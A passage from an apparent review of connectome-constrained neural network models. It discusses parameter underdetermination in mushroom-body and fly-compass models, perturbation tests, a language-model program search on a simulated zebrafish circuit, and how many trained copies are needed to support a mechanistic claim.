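Underdetermination also complicates comparisons with rewired networks, because the result can depend on parameters that the map leaves out. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested this with a model of the mushroom body. The model learns 60 odours in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment, and its score is its recall accuracy at the end. Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured parameters.

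One test compared the fly's connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons with a control that shuffled the Kenyon cells' identities across subtypes. The fly's wiring scored 0.09 higher than the control when each used its own best parameters, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with independent data.

The outcome depended mostly on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. Published imaging implies a share of about 44%, and at that share the model with the fly's wiring failed to learn at all. Liu reasonably interprets this as a flaw in the model.

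Other results were more robust. Having separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment improved learning in 51% of the 200 combinations, and the control that mixed the two groups did not do better in any of them.

FlyGM's controls were trained separately, so their parameters were not fitted to the fly's wiring. But FlyGM's advantage over the rewired graph could still depend on descriptor values that no real neuron could have.

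### Tasks and perturbations that rule out mechanisms

A richer task helps if it depends on the parameters that the original task left open. Suppose a second sensor, T, excites only B in the small circuit. The output is then

O = ( g_A − g_B ) · S − g_B · T

If the task also requires O to fall by 3 for each unit of T, B's gain must be 3 and A's must be 5. More practice with S alone would never have determined these values. Similarly, adding turns and uneven ground to a walking task may rule out mechanisms that work equally well on a straight path, whereas more straight walking may not.

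The added task also has to resemble what the animal's circuit does. *Training the Drosophila connectome as an autoencoder* (2025) describes a visual network with fly wiring, trained to reproduce its input instead of estimating motion. Its T4 cells became sensitive to direction, but their preferred directions differed from those measured in flies.

Perturbations can distinguish networks whose recordings in normal operation are identical. Silencing B leaves the output at 20 in network 1 but raises it to 50 in network 2, so recording only O is enough to tell them apart.

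*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025) applied this kind of test to recurrent networks fitted to recordings from mice. Optogenetics uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. Generic recurrent networks poorly predicted the effects of perturbations absent from their training data. Some of the biological constraints tried, which included spiking neurons and separate connection rules for excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions. A good fit to recorded activity is therefore not enough reason to trust a network as a causal model.

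### The head-direction circuit

Some circuits have such regular wiring that training produces the same kind of mechanism nearly every time. In the fly's head-direction circuit, for example, the neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity marks the fly's heading and moves around the ring when the fly turns. In this mechanism, which theorists call a ring attractor, activity returns to the ring after a disturbance but can rest anywhere along it.

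*From Synapses to Dynamics* (2025) started from the raw connectivity of this circuit and estimated the missing parameters for each cell type, not for each neuron or synapse. The resulting network held a heading and followed a range of turning speeds accurately, even though the measured wiring is clearly less symmetric than an ideal ring.

In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained 40 networks, built from the wiring of four flies, to remember a heading for 40 steps. Of the 36 that learned the task, 31 met their criteria for a ring attractor. Silencing the inhibitory Δ7 neurons increased the error in all 31. An explanation based on the ring and Δ7 would therefore apply to most of these networks, across four flies and several random starts. These networks agree with each other much more than the flyvis networks do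 for T4 and T5.

The parameters that produce the ring must be set precisely. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the networks' errors from 0.3–1.6 degrees to 10–28 degrees. To hold any heading, a small shift along the ring must neither fade nor grow, so each step must multiply it by almost exactly 1. If each step multiplied it by 0.99, only 67% of the shift would remain after 40 steps, and different headings would drift together.

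The parameters also failed on other maps. When Yad and Nabila moved them to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, where guessing gives 90. Networks trained on the male fly's map had errors of 13 to 74 degrees even on another version of the same map that kept more of its weak connections. A modeller's choice of which connections to ignore can therefore make a trained network fail, so an explanation of the network should state the map's version and synapse threshold.

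Training with random disturbances to the weights and activity made the networks more robust but less precise. The table gives median errors in degrees:

| Noise level in training | Normal weights | All weights reduced by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 21.4 | 22 |

In living flies, the bump gradually drifts from the true heading in darkness, and drifts much more slowly with a bright visual cue. This suggests that the fly's compass is approximate and that its senses keep correcting it. Training for perfect memory without sensory input may therefore have pushed the networks towards an unrealistically delicate solution. *From Synapses to Dynamics* describes its attractor as robust, and the difference might come from its training, which includes turning.

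### Accurate models of a simulated zebrafish

Nobody knows the complete mechanism of a real circuit, so researchers can't check directly whether a model has found it. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated zebrafish larva whose visual circuit is completely known. The researchers recorded 36 neural units while patterns drifted past the fish's eyes. A language model then wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict the activity, guided by the programs' accuracy on data held back from training.

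Without information about the wiring, the best program had almost ten times less error than the best standard forecasting methods under familiar conditions, but it did much worse on a combination of movements absent from its training data. Its mechanism was also wrong. In the fish, one layer of the visual circuit drives the next, and neurons in the second layer don't connect to one another. In the program, the second layer mostly drove itself, with little influence from the first.

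In another search, the language model received a list of which connections exist, without their signs or strengths. The best program recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two layers and the relative strengths of the connections. Its error in reproducing how the units influence one another was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained program's. It was also much more accurate on the unfamiliar combination of movements.

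Besides the list of connections, the language model also learned how the circuit is organised into stages and what the sensory inputs do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections. A search with an equally detailed but incorrect wiring diagram would show how much the correct connections contribute. Still, the result is strong evidence that structural information can turn an accurate predictor into a roughly correct explanation.

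Training data probably explains why this result differs from the one in flyvis, where networks did not reliably predict contrast preferences when training had to find the signs of the connections. Flyvis learned only from a task, while the zebrafish programs learned from noise-free recordings of every unit in the circuit. A connectome policy that learns only from rewards is much closer to flyvis.

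Lueckmann and colleagues also showed that a poorly chosen test can reject the correct model. When they ran the fish's true circuit without its sensory input, it did worse than a trivial model that predicted constant activity, because the circuit's activity fades without input. Predictions of a policy's activity should therefore take its sensory input into account.

### What this means for explaining one trained policy

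How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what it explains. To explain why a particular robot turns left, an engineer only needs to study the trained network in that robot, not an ensemble. The engineer can record every unit, silence parts of the network and test the explanation in new situations. If the robot runs network 2, B matters even if every other copy resembles network 1.

The claim that a fly's wiring leads a policy to use a certain mechanism requires several independently trained copies. If a different mechanism appears in a fraction p of training runs, the chance that n copies all miss it is

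( 1 − p )^n

If a mechanism appears in a fifth of runs, a sample of five copies would miss it about a third of the time, and a sample of ten about 11% of the time. Two flyvis models, 4% of the ensemble, still worked without T4 and T5, and a sample of ten would miss a mechanism that rare about two times out of three. Agreement among a few copies can therefore show that a mechanism is common, but it can't show that other mechanisms are impossible.

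Removing FlyGM's neuron descriptors would leave far fewer parameters that can differ between runs, but that version would still need an ensemble. The fly part of flyvis has only 734 trained parameters, and they were enough to give T4c opposite preferences in different runs.

The hardest claim to support is that the living fly uses the same mechanism. Recordings from flies can help select among the trained copies, but the same recordings can't also test the claim. If a researcher keeps only the copies in which the steering neuron DNa02 is active at the right times, the explanation should be tested on something else, such as how a turn changes when DNa02 is silenced. The researcher should record each remaining copy's prediction before looking at the result in flies.
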